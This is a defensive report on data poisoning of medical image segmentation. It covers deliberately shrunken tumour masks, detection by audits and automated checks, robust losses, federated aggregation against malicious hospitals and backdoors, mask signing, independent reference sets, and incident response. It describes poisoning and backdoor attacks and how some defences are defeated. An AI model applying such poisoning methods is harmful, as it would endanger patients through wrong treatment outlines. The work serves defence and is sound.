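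Sometimes all the experts differ from the reference in the same direction. In *Interobserver variability in organ delineation on radiotherapy treatment planning for nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, four physicians outlined tumours with an average reference volume of 30 cm³. Each physician's outlines were on average 19 to 31 cm³ too large, so no method of combining the four sets could be expected to recover the reference volume.

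A version of STAPLE that works with distances shows why. Warfield, Zou and Wells (2008), in *Validation of image segmentation by estimating rater bias and variance*, treat each annotator's measurement as the sum of three parts:

measurement = true value + annotator's consistent error + scattered error

If every annotator draws the edge 2 mm too far in, an estimate that puts the true edge 2 mm too far in and sets everyone's consistent error to zero fits the masks as well as the correct estimate. Comparing the masks can reveal that one annotator draws 2 mm inside another, but not where the true edge is. The 2008 method recovered the errors of ten simulated annotators, but five had an error of +10 units and five of −10, so their errors cancelled out.

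Xing, Prince and Landman (2016), in *Investigation of Bias in Continuous Medical Image Label Fusion*, proved that this method never corrects its starting assumption about consistent error. They then simulated six annotators marking points on an image. Starting from the annotators' average position gave a typical error of 2.0 pixels when their errors went in random directions, and 5.9 pixels when three of them shared an error of about 10 pixels. With outside information about each annotator's usual error, the typical error fell to 0.8 pixels. An audit therefore needs a separately controlled reference set, with masks from outside the group it is checking.

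### Other weaknesses of STAPLE

STAPLE can also go wrong when the annotators have no errors in common. A simulation study by He tested it on two-dimensional images with five annotators. When the target filled 5% of the image, STAPLE's consensus had a Dice score of 0.28, compared with 0.84 for a majority vote. At 0.5%, the scores were 0.05 and 0.56. Real tumours often fill a similarly small part of a scan, but He did not test real scans.

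With three simulated annotators, STAPLE's consensus included every voxel that any one of them had marked, so one annotator who enlarged masks could have determined the result alone. In the ten-voxel example, however, STAPLE rejected the voxel that only B had marked. The outcome depends on the pattern of errors and on how much background the image contains. *Morphologically-Aware Consensus Computation via Heuristics-based IterATive Optimization (MACCHIatO)* (2023) shows that adding empty background around the same seven masks can change the consensus.

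STAPLE's result also depends on its starting guess. He ran the algorithm from 20 starting points, and with five annotators the best and worst results differed by 0.54 in Dice score. He recommends a majority vote for groups of up to ten annotators. Projects that use STAPLE can try several starting points and run it only on voxels where annotators disagree. According to *Label Fusion Strategy Selection*, restricting it to those voxels improved its results considerably.

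### What an audit can establish about intent

An audit can show that the masks saved under one account depart from the protocol, by how much and for which patients. It can rarely show that someone meant to do harm, because honest annotators also make consistent errors. Xing and colleagues gave six people 15 minutes' training and asked them to mark two points on each of 41 heart images. One of them, a misinformed beginner, put the same point too far to the right on every image, a pattern that an attacker might also produce.

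An error confined to one scanner or tumour type is more suspicious, but the annotator may have misread a rule that applies only to those cases. The auditor can explain the rule and ask the annotator to outline some of the cases again. If the error disappears, a misunderstanding is more likely, though someone who altered the masks deliberately could also draw them correctly when asked.

The audit may not identify who drew the outline. Someone could have used a stolen login or changed the file in storage after the annotator finished it. Comparing the saved versions and access records can help rule this out, but evidence of a motive would have to come from other sources, such as messages or payments. The developer can correct the masks without waiting for that evidence.

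## Automated checks for altered masks, and training that tolerates them

Re-reading cases by hand is slow, so developers also use software to look for bad masks. The software can check every mask in a dataset, but it needs something to compare each one with, such as another model's outline or the scan itself. If an attacker has also corrupted that reference, the software can accept false masks and flag correct ones.

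The simplest checks apply fixed rules. *An AI tool for automated analysis of large-scale unstructured clinical cine CMR* (2022) lists rules that flag a heart mask if, for example, a chamber has zero volume, there is a gap between marked slices, or stray voxels make up more than a tenth of the total. Such rules catch gross mistakes, but a tumour outline that is 2 mm too small all the way round passes them all.

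### Checks that watch the model train

A mask that conflicts with most of the others is harder for a network to fit, which can be noticeable during training. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues tested two checks based on this idea. They used 500 heart ultrasound images with masks of the left ventricle, its muscular wall and the left atrium. They altered some masks by leaving part of a structure unmarked, shrinking or enlarging its outline, or giving one structure another's label, then trained a U-Net with cross-entropy loss.

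One check flags masks with an unusually high loss. The other flags images whose gradients vary unusually from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. Gradients measure how sensitive the network's output is to small changes. If one gradient value for an image is 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 over five epochs, its standard deviation is 0.04. For another image, with values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.33. The check scores each image by averaging the standard deviations of all its gradient values.

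The researchers altered 25% of the masks at random and measured how many each check found:

| Random error | Found by loss | Found by gradient variance | Correct masks flagged by loss | Correct masks flagged by gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part left unmarked | 32% | 86% | 3% | 9% |
| Outline shrunk or enlarged | 87% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Wrong structure's label | 100% | 100% | 13% | 1% |

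The gradient check did well, but these errors varied from image to image, so the network had no single false pattern to learn. The published detection results do not cover consistent errors. Hearts are also more predictable in shape and position than tumours, which probably makes a false heart mask easier to detect.

The researchers did test consistent errors in the next step, which repaired suspect masks during training. After the first ten epochs, the software replaced every flagged mask with the average of the model's recent predictions for that image, and repeated this every five epochs. The table shows how closely the altered masks matched the originals before and after repair for these errors.

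| Share of masks altered | Part left unmarked | Outline shrunk | Wrong structure's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| After repair, 12.5% altered | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| After repair, 25% altered | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| After repair, 50% altered | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

When an eighth of the masks had been shrunk, repair raised the Dice score of those masks from 0.52 to 0.87, but it made almost no difference when half had been shrunk. The repaired masks are copies of the model's predictions, so once the model has learned to draw structures too small, the repaired masks are also too small.

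The rule for flagging masks may also have failed. It flags scores above Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where a quarter of scores lie below Q1 and a quarter above Q3. Suppose correct masks score about 1 and altered ones about 10. If an eighth of the masks are altered, Q1 and Q3 are both close to 1, so the threshold is too, and the rule flags the altered masks. If half are altered, Q3 is about 10 and the threshold rises to about 23.5, so the rule flags nothing.

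Repair improved the masks more than it improved the model trained on them. A plain U-Net already coped well with random errors, and repair helped only slightly when a small share of masks had consistent errors. Islam and colleagues recommend using repair selectively, and note that annotation errors usually affect less than 10% of the data. Selective repair is reasonable for honest mistakes, but an attacker can concentrate false masks in one group of patients.

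In the earlier scanner example, with 40 of 60 masks drawn 2 mm too small, the model's outline is about 1.4 mm from the typical correct mask but only 0.6 mm from the typical false one. A check based on the loss would therefore tend to flag the 20 correct masks.

### Comparing masks with another model's outlines

A developer can avoid this problem by comparing each mask with the output of a separate model. An, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, describe an earlier check for organs in the head and neck that flagged outlines that overlapped poorly with a second network's. They point out that outlines containing the same error can still overlap well. The second network therefore has to be trained on masks that the attacker could not reach, because even a different network design would probably learn the same consistent error from the same masks.

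Another check, reverse classification accuracy, builds a small model from the suspect mask alone and tests it on reference scans with known masks. If the suspect mask is good, the model should do well on at least one reference scan. The result depends on the reference masks being correct, and a small model trained on one case is unlikely to place an edge to the nearest millimetre.

Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, trained a network to detect errors that they had planted in masks. They deleted objects, gave objects the wrong label or added objects that were not there. The detector learned to mark these errors using the image, the altered mask and the prediction of a reference network trained for the same task.

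On street scenes, the detector found 96% of planted errors, and 40% of its warnings were correct. It found 70% of the real errors that the researchers had confirmed, but only 6.6% of its warnings were correct, so a reviewer would have to look at about 15 warnings to find one error. The 70% may be too high, because the researchers checked only possible errors that this detector or an older one had flagged. The detector did better on microscope images of cells, where 95 of its 319 warnings (30%) in a sample of 200 images were real errors.

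For street scenes, the detector worked slightly better without the original image, using only the mask, the reference network's prediction and a map of their differences. It was therefore mostly learning which disagreements mattered, with little independent evidence about what was in the scene. If the mask and the prediction both put a tumour's edge 2 mm too far in, the detector would find no disagreement there.

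### Learned judges of mask quality

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation via a Vision-Language Judge*, trained a model called SegAE to grade masks of 142 structures on CT scans. It takes a slice, its mask and the structure's name, and predicts the Dice score the mask would get against a correct one.

Training SegAE required masks of known quality. The researchers saved a segmentation model at ten points between its 10th and 500th epochs and had each version outline the same scans, which produced masks ranging from poor in the early versions to good in the later ones. SegAE learned to predict each mask's Dice score against the dataset's own mask. The final training data contained about four million pairs of slices and masks from 50 scans.

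SegAE's predictions had a correlation of 0.902 with the measured Dice scores, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. It needs about 0.06 seconds per three-dimensional mask, so it could grade eight organs in each of the 5,195 scans in AbdomenAtlas in about 40 minutes. It estimated that 12.6% of the organ masks in AbdomenAtlas would have Dice scores below 0.8, compared with 1.7% in a small collection annotated by hand.

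The researchers also shrank and enlarged masks from a separate dataset. The correlation was 0.850 for shrunken masks and 0.775 for enlarged ones, so SegAE can usually rank masks by how badly someone has altered them. The smallest change it can detect can't be determined from these figures, because large errors can produce a high correlation even if SegAE cannot tell small ones apart.

Some evidence suggests that SegAE also works on tumours, which it did not see in training. The researchers used it to choose the best 20 of 100 model-generated masks and added them to a small training set. The resulting model detected liver tumours with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 72.7% when they chose the masks at random. However, a mask with an inaccurate edge can still help a model find tumours.

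The judge model learns what counts as a good mask from its training data. The dataset behind SegAE contains AI-made masks, though people screened the 50 scans used in the final stage. If those masks had all been slightly too small, SegAE would have learned to give its highest scores to masks with the same error.

### Error maps and AI reviewers

An error map gives every voxel a probability of being wrong, which shows a reviewer where to look in a way that a single grade cannot. In *SegQC*, Specktor-Fadida, Ben-Sira and colleagues (2024) trained a U-Net to produce such maps from a scan and its mask, and tested it on MRI scans of the fetal brain, fetal body and placenta. On masks that people had corrected, the network found 77% of the larger errors in the body and 74% of those in the brain. About half of its warnings were correct.

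SERA, the November 2026 system from An and colleagues, uses a general-purpose AI model to review masks in steps similar to an expert's. A small statistical model first ranks the slices by warning signs, such as a sudden change in the mask's area. The AI model (GPT-6 Astra in the main tests) then examines the suspicious slices, views the same spot from other directions and measures the tissue's brightness. For doubtful findings, SERA sends the AI model a separate request to reassess the evidence without showing it the earlier conclusion.

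The researchers tested SERA on nine CT and MRI datasets. It found 74% of the slices with errors, and 76% of the slices it flagged had errors. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 75.1%, compared with 69.5% for the best older method. The score ranged from 61% for the pancreas on MRI to 86% for the spleen on CT. Reviewing a slice with the AI model cost about $0.46. Having the model review every slice raised the F1 score to 78.5% but used about 30 times as much AI processing.

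SERA is harder to mislead with false masks than a check that only compares masks, because it also looks for a visible edge in the scan. It still depends partly on masks, because it learns each organ's normal brightness and drawing rules from reference masks. So far it has checked only organ masks drawn by models, and a tumour's normal appearance would be harder to describe than an organ's.

A hospital cannot tell from any of these scores how many errors remain after review. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) notes that earlier methods produce grades or rankings without specifying how much of an image a reviewer should see, or what share of errors would then go unseen.

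### Could they find a shift of one or two millimetres?

None of these studies shows that a check can detect a consistent shift of one or two millimetres, and some of the methods deliberately ignore small differences. Specktor-Fadida and colleagues removed a band along the boundary, because experts often disagree there, and then scored only errors larger than 100 mm² in a slice. For the fetal body, removing the band raised the share of errors found from 55% to 77%. The filter therefore helps with the task they designed it for, but it would also hide a narrow shift along the whole edge.

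SERA has size limits too. Its developers ignored error patches smaller than 25 mm² when scoring it, and they trained its slice-ranking component only on errors of at least 150 mm². The table shows the area of the rim that an inward shift of the outline removes from the largest slice of a round tumour.

| Tumour diameter | 1 mm shift | 2 mm shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 28 mm² | 50 mm² |
| 30 mm | 91 mm² | 176 mm² |
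| 60 mm | 185 mm² | 364 mm² |

Even a 2 mm inward shift in the outline of a 10 mm tumour, which removes 78% of the tumour's volume, produces an error well below the size that SERA's ranking step learned to look for. On a larger tumour, the same shift produces an error above that size, but SERA's published results do not show how well it finds errors shaped like thin rims.

The other studies did not test small shifts either. The shrunken heart masks had a Dice score of 0.52 against the originals, so they probably covered only about a third of each structure. Penquitt and colleagues removed, mislabelled and invented objects in the annotations, but did not shift any edges. A developer who used SegAE and reviewed only masks with a predicted Dice score below 0.8 would miss a 1 mm inward shift on a 30 mm tumour even if every prediction were perfect, because the shifted mask would score 0.90.

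A stricter check of single masks would flag a large share of honest work, since experts' outlines often differ by this much. Combining software with the audit method from the previous section might be a better way to find small consistent shifts. A model trained on independently controlled masks could outline every case, and the auditor could compare the average signed surface distance for each annotator and scanner. As with a human second reader, the model's bias would largely cancel out in these comparisons. The method would still need testing on tumours, since the model could make different errors on different scanners.

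### Training that tolerates false masks

Developers can also try to limit the damage without identifying every false mask. One option is a robust loss, which reduces the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model. Ordinary cross-entropy does the opposite, because its penalty, −ln p, keeps growing as the probability p that the model gives to the label approaches zero. Generalised cross-entropy replaces it with:

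Loss = (1 − pᵏ) / k

With k = 0.7, a common setting, the loss cannot exceed 1.43. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.01, that label shifts the model's score about 1/25 as much as it would under ordinary cross-entropy.

In the earlier example of ten similar tumours, where seven masks included a certain voxel, generalised cross-entropy raises the ideal tumour probability from 0.70 to 0.94, so the three masks that leave the voxel out have much less influence. This helps if those three are false. But the ideal probability still exceeds one half whenever more than half of the masks include the voxel, so if the seven are false, the network becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

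Down-weighting keeps every mask but gives suspicious ones less weight in the training loss. It has the same weakness. If software halved the weight of the 20 correct masks in the scanner example because they disagreed with the model, the false masks' share of the total weight would rise from 67% to 80%.

*FedA3I* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared several training methods that tolerate faulty outlines, using ultrasound images of breast tumours. The study simulated 50 hospitals, each with its own drawing habits that had a consistent and a random part. About 80% of the hospitals drew tumours too small in one version and too large in the other. The table shows Dice scores on the test set for models trained with cross-entropy or a variant of it.

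| Training method | Most hospitals draw too small | Most hospitals draw too large |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.653 | 0.685 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy, another robust loss | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| Correcting masks during training | 0.618 | 0.702 |

No method helped much in both cases, and most of the differences were about as large as the variation between training runs. This is what the majority rule predicts, since most of the masks were wrong in the same direction.

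Adding soft Dice loss to cross-entropy made a bigger difference. It raised the score from 0.653 to 0.723 when most hospitals outlined tumours too small, but slightly lowered it, from 0.685 to 0.673, when most outlined them too large. Soft Dice favours larger outlines, so it partly offset the undersized ones. As with the adjusted loss function that Marcinkiewicz and Mrukwa tried, a developer would need to know whether the outlines were too small or too large before deciding to use it.

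### When nobody central can see the masks

In federated learning, each hospital sends the central server only its changes to the model's weights, called an update, so the server cannot check the masks. Hospitals could check their own masks, but the coordinator would have to trust the results.

The server normally averages the updates, giving more weight to hospitals with more cases. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that one malicious hospital can defeat any scheme of this kind. The hospital can send numbers large enough to move the average anywhere, whatever its fixed weight. It can also plant a backdoor. In *Secure yet fragile* (2026), backdoors in medical image classifiers succeeded on up to 100% of images containing the trigger when the server used plain averaging.

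Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of unusual updates. The median takes the middle value for each weight in the model. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Suppose five hospitals send these changes for one weight, and hospital E is malicious:

| E's approach | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
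| Extreme value | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 5.00 | 1.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Slightly low value | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both rules remove the extreme value. They make almost no difference to the slightly low one, which could have come from an honest hospital.

Other rules compare whole updates. Krum uses only the update that is closest to its neighbours. *Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging* (Alkhunaizi, Kamzolov and colleagues, 2022) introduces Distance-based Outlier Suppression (DOS), which measures how far each update is from all the others and gives outliers less weight.

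The researchers tested these rules with ten simulated hospitals and a model that detects diseases on chest X-rays. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks an image with a disease above one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Rule | No attack | One hospital flips labels | Four hospitals send random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
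| Trimmed mean | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Krum | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| DOS | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Robust rules made a large difference against random noise. No rule beat plain averaging against label flipping, which is much closer to annotation poisoning. Label flipping hardly lowered the average AUC even with plain averaging, because it affected only one of 13 diagnoses. Alkhunaizi and colleagues note that accuracy for the targeted diagnosis does suffer, but their main results do not show whether a robust rule prevents this.

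Attacks have also defeated these rules in experiments. An attack designed against Krum cut its AUC to 0.50, while DOS kept 0.65. DOS failed on skin lesion photographs, with an AUC of 0.55, when 60% of the hospitals were malicious. *DISBELIEVE* (Joshi, Upadhya and colleagues, 2023) then defeated DOS, Krum and the trimmed mean with no more than four in ten hospitals malicious, lowering classification performance by up to 28%.

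These attackers controlled the updates themselves. An annotator who can change only masks has less power, because the hospital's software still trains the model normally. But the resulting update may look like one from a hospital with unusual patients or a different drawing style. A strict rule could therefore exclude an honest hospital whose data would improve the model most.

Privacy protection makes detection harder. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the hospitals' updates, so it cannot work out details of a hospital's patients from its update, but it also cannot see which hospital sent a harmful one. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a compromise in which the server sees sums for overlapping groups. Suppose hospitals 1, 2 and 4 form one group and hospitals 2, 3 and 5 form another. If both groups fail a test, hospital 2 is the main suspect.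 If only the first fails, the main suspects are hospitals 1 and 4. The method worked well in classification tests, but smaller groups give the hospitals less privacy.

*GuardFed* describes newer defences in which the server tests each update on its own data. This could reveal a harmful update that passes the other rules. For tumour outlines, the server would need correct masks for the affected kind of patient, because an average over all patients could hide an error confined to one scanner.

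### Evidence on federated tumour outlines

There appears to be little evidence on how robust aggregation performs when a hospital deliberately alters tumour masks. "Robust" can also mean able to cope with differences between institutions, as it does in *Robust Learning Protocol for Federated Tumor Segmentation Challenge* (2022). Rawat, Zizzo and colleagues trained a brain tumour model on data from 23 institutions but did not simulate an attack.

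The researchers compared plain averaging with five other ways of weighting the updates. The best Dice score was 0.785, compared with 0.777 for plain averaging. One scheme gave more weight to updates close to the average, as a defence might, and scored 0.778. They ran each scheme only once and describe the gains as marginal.

Wu and colleagues' own method comes closer to addressing the problem by giving less weight to hospitals whose masks seem poor. The server first trains a model by plain averaging. Each hospital then measures how badly this model fits its masks just inside and just outside the tumour edge, and sends both measurements back. A hospital where the mismatch is mainly inside the edge probably draws tumours too large, and one where it is mainly outside probably draws them too small. The server sorts the hospitals into these two groups, reduces the weight of the most extreme ones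 in each and gives the groups equal influence.

With cross-entropy loss, this raised the Dice score for breast tumours from 0.653 to 0.690 when most hospitals drew the outlines too small, and from 0.685 to 0.744 when most drew them too large. Combined with soft Dice loss, it reached 0.753 and 0.767 respectively. No central party had to see the masks.

The method works because some hospitals draw tumours too large and others too small, so the early model's outlines fall near the true edge. If every hospital drew tumours too small, the early model would too, and the hospital closest to the truth would appear to draw them too large. Giving the two groups equal influence could also help an attacker. Suppose 45 of 50 hospitals draw correctly and five deliberately draw too small. If the server put those five in a group of their own, their share of the influence on the last layer of the network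 could rise from a tenth to a half. The method also depends on each hospital reporting its two numbers honestly.

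## Securing the annotation pipeline and responding to a suspected attack

Software checks and robust training work poorly when false masks outnumber correct ones in some group of cases. Developers can make such an attack harder by limiting who can change masks, recording every change and testing models on masks from outside the pipeline.

### Integrity, provenance and correctness

Security software can check whether anyone has changed a mask since sign-off (its integrity) and record who made each change, when and with what tool (its provenance). But it cannot check whether the mask matches the patient's anatomy (its correctness).

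To check whether a mask has changed since sign-off, software computes the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and compares it with the hash recorded then. Changing even one voxel gives a different hash. An attacker who could edit both the mask and the stored hash could replace them together, but a digital signature would expose the replacement. The signer's software signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file.

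The signature should cover the whole mask file and the hash of the scan it belongs to. A mask's header records its position and orientation, so a changed header can move an outline without changing any voxel's label. Including the scan's hash reveals when someone has attached a genuine mask to the wrong scan, an error that did a lot of damage in the training experiments.

A signed mask can still be wrong. Suppose a tumour fills voxels 3 to 6 of the ten-voxel row used earlier, but an annotator deliberately marks only voxels 4 and 5. She signs the mask, and a hurried reviewer approves and signs it too. Years later, the hash still matches, both signatures are valid and the record correctly names her as the author, even though the mask leaves out half the tumour.

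| What happened | Integrity | Provenance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An annotator signed a false mask | Intact | Accurate | Wrong |
| A thief used an annotator's login to sign a false mask | Intact | Names the wrong person | Wrong |
| Someone altered a correct mask in storage | Broken | Has no entry for the change | Wrong |
| A correct mask came from an old archive without records | Unknown | Missing | Right |

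In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies recommend attaching signed information about a file's origin and edits, but note that this information alone cannot show whether the content is true. Controls on records therefore cannot replace review by people who look at the scan. After an attack, though, the records show which other masks the same account changed.

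### Controls before and during annotation

Each annotator needs an individual account with access only to their assigned cases, a practice called least privilege. This stops annotators from altering colleagues' masks and limits the damage from a stolen login, but they can still draw false outlines on their own cases. The restrictions also depend on up-to-date software, because flaws like those in CVAT can let users bypass them.

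The pre-annotation model needs its own checks because it can influence every annotator at once. Verifying the signature on a downloaded model shows whether someone has swapped the file, and opening it on an isolated machine limits the damage if it contains malicious code. The NSA also advises developers to get assurances from the supplier that the model wasn't trained on data known to be compromised, though these depend on how well the supplier checked the data.

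A more direct test is to give annotators a random half of the scans without a pre-annotation. If the outlines they draw from scratch are correct on average, but those that start from a pre-annotation are 1.4 mm too small, the pre-annotations are biasing honest annotators. If annotators leave 70% of an error uncorrected, as the physicians in the bladder study did, the model's outlines are probably about 2 mm too small.

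Random case assignment makes it harder to poison one group of patients. In the earlier scanner example, an attacker altered 40 of the 60 masks from one scanner. Suppose this attacker annotates 200 of the dataset's 1,000 cases. If annotators choose their own cases, the attacker can take those 40. If software assigns cases at random, the attacker can expect 12 of the 60, and the chance of getting more than half of them is less than one in a million. If honest annotators' outlines have a scatter of 2 mm, a 2 mm inward shift in 12 masks would move the model's outline by about 0.4 mm, compared with 1.4 mm for 40 masks.

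Random assignment protects small groups of cases less well. If a dataset contains only five cases of a rare tumour, an annotator who labels a fifth of all cases has about a 6% chance of being assigned at least three of them. Rare tumours may also need a specialist, which leaves fewer annotators to choose from.

Limiting the share of cases that any one person annotates can help, provided the limit applies within each scanner, hospital and tumour type as well as across the whole dataset. Vendors need a limit too. If ten contractors each annotate 6% of the cases and all work for one vendor, someone who breaks into that vendor's systems could alter 60% of the masks.

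### Controls on review and storage

Annotators should not be able to approve their own masks or choose who reviews them. The *AMPLIFAI* project followed the first of these rules. Together, they make it harder for one dishonest annotator to get a plainly false mask into the training set. Reviewers may still miss small shifts in an outline, so some cases also need a blind second reading.

Assigning reviewers at random also makes collusion less effective. Suppose ten people both annotate and review, and two of them collude. If software sends each mask to one of the other nine at random, each colluder will review only about 11% of the other's masks.

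After approval, the main risk is that someone changes the mask in storage. The NSA recommends that organisations digitally sign the original data and that anyone who later changes the data sign their changes. It also recommends an append-only ledger, in which people can add entries but not alter or delete old ones. If someone edits an approved mask, the software should save a new version and require a new approval. The training software should reject any version without valid signatures.

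These measures stop an intruder who can reach the storage system but not the signing keys. They are much weaker if the annotation tool signs automatically for anyone who logs in, because a stolen password would then be enough to sign false masks. Requiring a physical security key makes a stolen password less useful. Developers should also record which mask versions were used to train each model, so that they can find every model trained on a suspect mask.

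### A reference set under separate control

A poisoned model can pass evaluation on a test set from the same pipeline because the test masks may contain the same error as the training masks. Suppose an attacker has made every outline 2 mm too small, including those in the test set. The table compares how a model that learned this error and a model that draws outlines correctly would score on spherical tumours 30 mm across.

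| Model | Test masks from the same pipeline | Independent reference masks |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Dice 1.00, signed distance 0 mm | Dice 0.79, signed distance −2 mm |
| Correct | Dice 0.79, signed distance +2 mm | Dice 1.00, signed distance 0 mm |

The pipeline's test would lead the developer to release the poisoned model and reject the correct one. Repeating the test on more cases from the same pipeline would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

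An independent reference set needs annotators from outside the project, masks drawn without the project's pre-annotations, and storage that the project's administrators cannot reach. If they could reach it, an attacker with one stolen administrator account could alter both the training masks and the reference masks. A custodian can run each new model on the reference scans and give the developers only the results, including the signed surface distance for each scanner, hospital and tumour type.

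An average over the whole set is not enough, because it can hide an attack on one scanner's patients. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, the preprint of Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues' threat study (2025), reports that standard pre-sale validation of medical AI products focuses on overall accuracy.

Developers should not train on the reference set, even though fine-tuning on its clean masks might repair some damage. Once a model has learned from those cases, they are no longer an independent test of it. Using the set to choose the best of many models also makes it somewhat less independent, so the custodian should replace some of the cases from time to time. The set also can't reveal a backdoor unless some of its scans contain the trigger.

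In the published version of their study, Abtahi and colleagues propose another check that continues after a model is in use, based on a framework called MEDLEY. A hospital would run several models on the same cases, including older versions and other vendors' products, and record how often they normally disagree. A sudden rise in disagreement for one group of patients would prompt an investigation. The proposal is theoretical, and the researchers have not measured its cost or false-alarm rate. For tumour outlines, the models would need to be trained on masks from different sources.

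### Investigating a compromised account

Suppose a developer's security team discovers that an intruder has been using an annotator's account for several weeks. In that time, the account saved 200 of the dataset's 1,000 masks, including 40 of the 60 from one scanner. Hospitals are already using a model trained on the dataset. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The developer first suspends the account, cancels its signing key and stops all training on the dataset. Before anyone corrects a mask, staff copy the masks, access logs and models to read-only storage, because corrections could destroy evidence. Investigators need this copy, which is kept away from training. The NSA advises against storing suspicious data found before it enters a system, but here the data is already in the system.

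The developer also has to decide quickly what hospitals should do during the investigation. Hospitals could go back to an older model or outline tumours by hand. Waiting for proof could expose more patients to wrong outlines, but an older model may have other weaknesses.

Next, staff trace the suspect masks. The saved lists show that models 4 and 5 were trained on them and model 3 was not, so model 3 is a possible replacement. Model 4 also produced pre-annotations for 300 scans in the next dataset. Honest annotators corrected those outlines but may have left part of the error, so the developer holds these outlines back until experts have checked a sample. Staff also look for signs that the intruder reached other accounts.

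Outside experts then re-read a sample of scans without seeing the existing masks. The sample includes scans that other annotators labelled from the same scanner, to check whether the scanner explains the difference.

| Masks | Cases re-read | Average signed distance from the new outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect account, affected scanner | 25 | −1.9 mm |
| Suspect account, other scanners | 25 | −0.1 mm |
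| Other annotators, affected scanner | 20 | +0.1 mm |

If individual differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 mm, each average has a standard error of about 0.3 mm. That makes the 2.0 mm gap between the suspect account and the other annotators on the same scanner much too large to be chance. The result for the other scanners is less certain, because a sample of 25 could easily miss a shift of 0.5 mm. The developer therefore excludes all 200 masks for now.

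To find out whether these masks changed the model, the developer trains new models from scratch, because starting from model 4 or 5 could carry the error over. One model uses all the masks and another leaves out the 200 suspect ones. A third leaves out 200 masks at random, 40 from the affected scanner and 160 from the others, to show the effect of having less data. The developer repeats each training run several times because results vary, then tests the models on the reference set.

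| Training masks | Signed distance, affected scanner | Signed distance, other scanners |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | −1.4 mm | 0.0 mm |
| Without the 200 suspect masks | −0.1 mm | 0.0 mm |
| Without 200 random masks | −1.4 mm | 0.0 mm |

Removing random masks does not help because about two thirds of the affected scanner's remaining masks are still false. The error disappears only when the developer removes the suspect masks, which is strong evidence that they caused it. Removing them leaves 20 masks from the affected scanner, so the developer should have independent annotators redraw the other 40 before releasing a new model.

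### Telling hospitals and regulators

Hospitals need to know which model versions and scanners the error affects, when those versions were in use, and how far and in which direction the outlines moved. For a spherical tumour 30 mm across, a 1.4 mm inward shift leaves out about 25% of the volume. Hospitals should first check patients who are still having treatment, because planners can still change their treatment. They should check the outlines that clinicians approved, since some clinicians will have corrected the model's errors.

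The developer should contact hospitals and check its legal duties without waiting for the retraining results, because some reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of a possible incident.

| Rule | When it applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | A serious incident involving the device | 15 days, or 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health, or 2 for a serious public health threat |
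| US device reporting rules (21 CFR Part 803) | The device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| US rules on corrections and removals (21 CFR Part 806) | The company corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk | 10 working days |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A security breach, including unlawful alteration of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours |

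A retrained model may need a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before hospitals can use it. Companies can prepare with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and how the company will assess them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a company can change an approved device without a further application if the change follows such a plan and the device remains safe and effective. A plan that covers retraining after bad masks are removed could save time in an emergency.

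### Cost and privacy

Hashes, signatures and access rules take little work per mask once they are in place, but having experts draw reference outlines takes much more. A reference set with 24 cases for each of 15 combinations of scanner and tumour type, enough to detect an average shift of about 1 mm in each combination, would contain 360 cases. At the speeds measured for *Merlin Plus*, one reader drawing from scratch would need between 96 hours if all the tumours were small and 312 hours if all were larger. Using three readers per case would triple the total hours.

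A small developer might not be able to afford this for every group. It could start with groups where one annotator or vendor drew a large share of the masks, and those where a small boundary error would do the most harm. Several developers could also share a reference set, though an attacker would then have more to gain by corrupting it.

Privacy rules affect who can take part in an audit, because outside readers need access to patients' scans. This may require new agreements or a secure system that lets them view scans without downloading them. Removing hospital and scanner names protects patients but prevents the auditor from checking each hospital or scanner separately. A custodian can allow these checks by replacing the names with codes and storing the key separately. Records of an annotator's errors and logins are also personal data, so employers need clear rules on who can see them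 and for how long.

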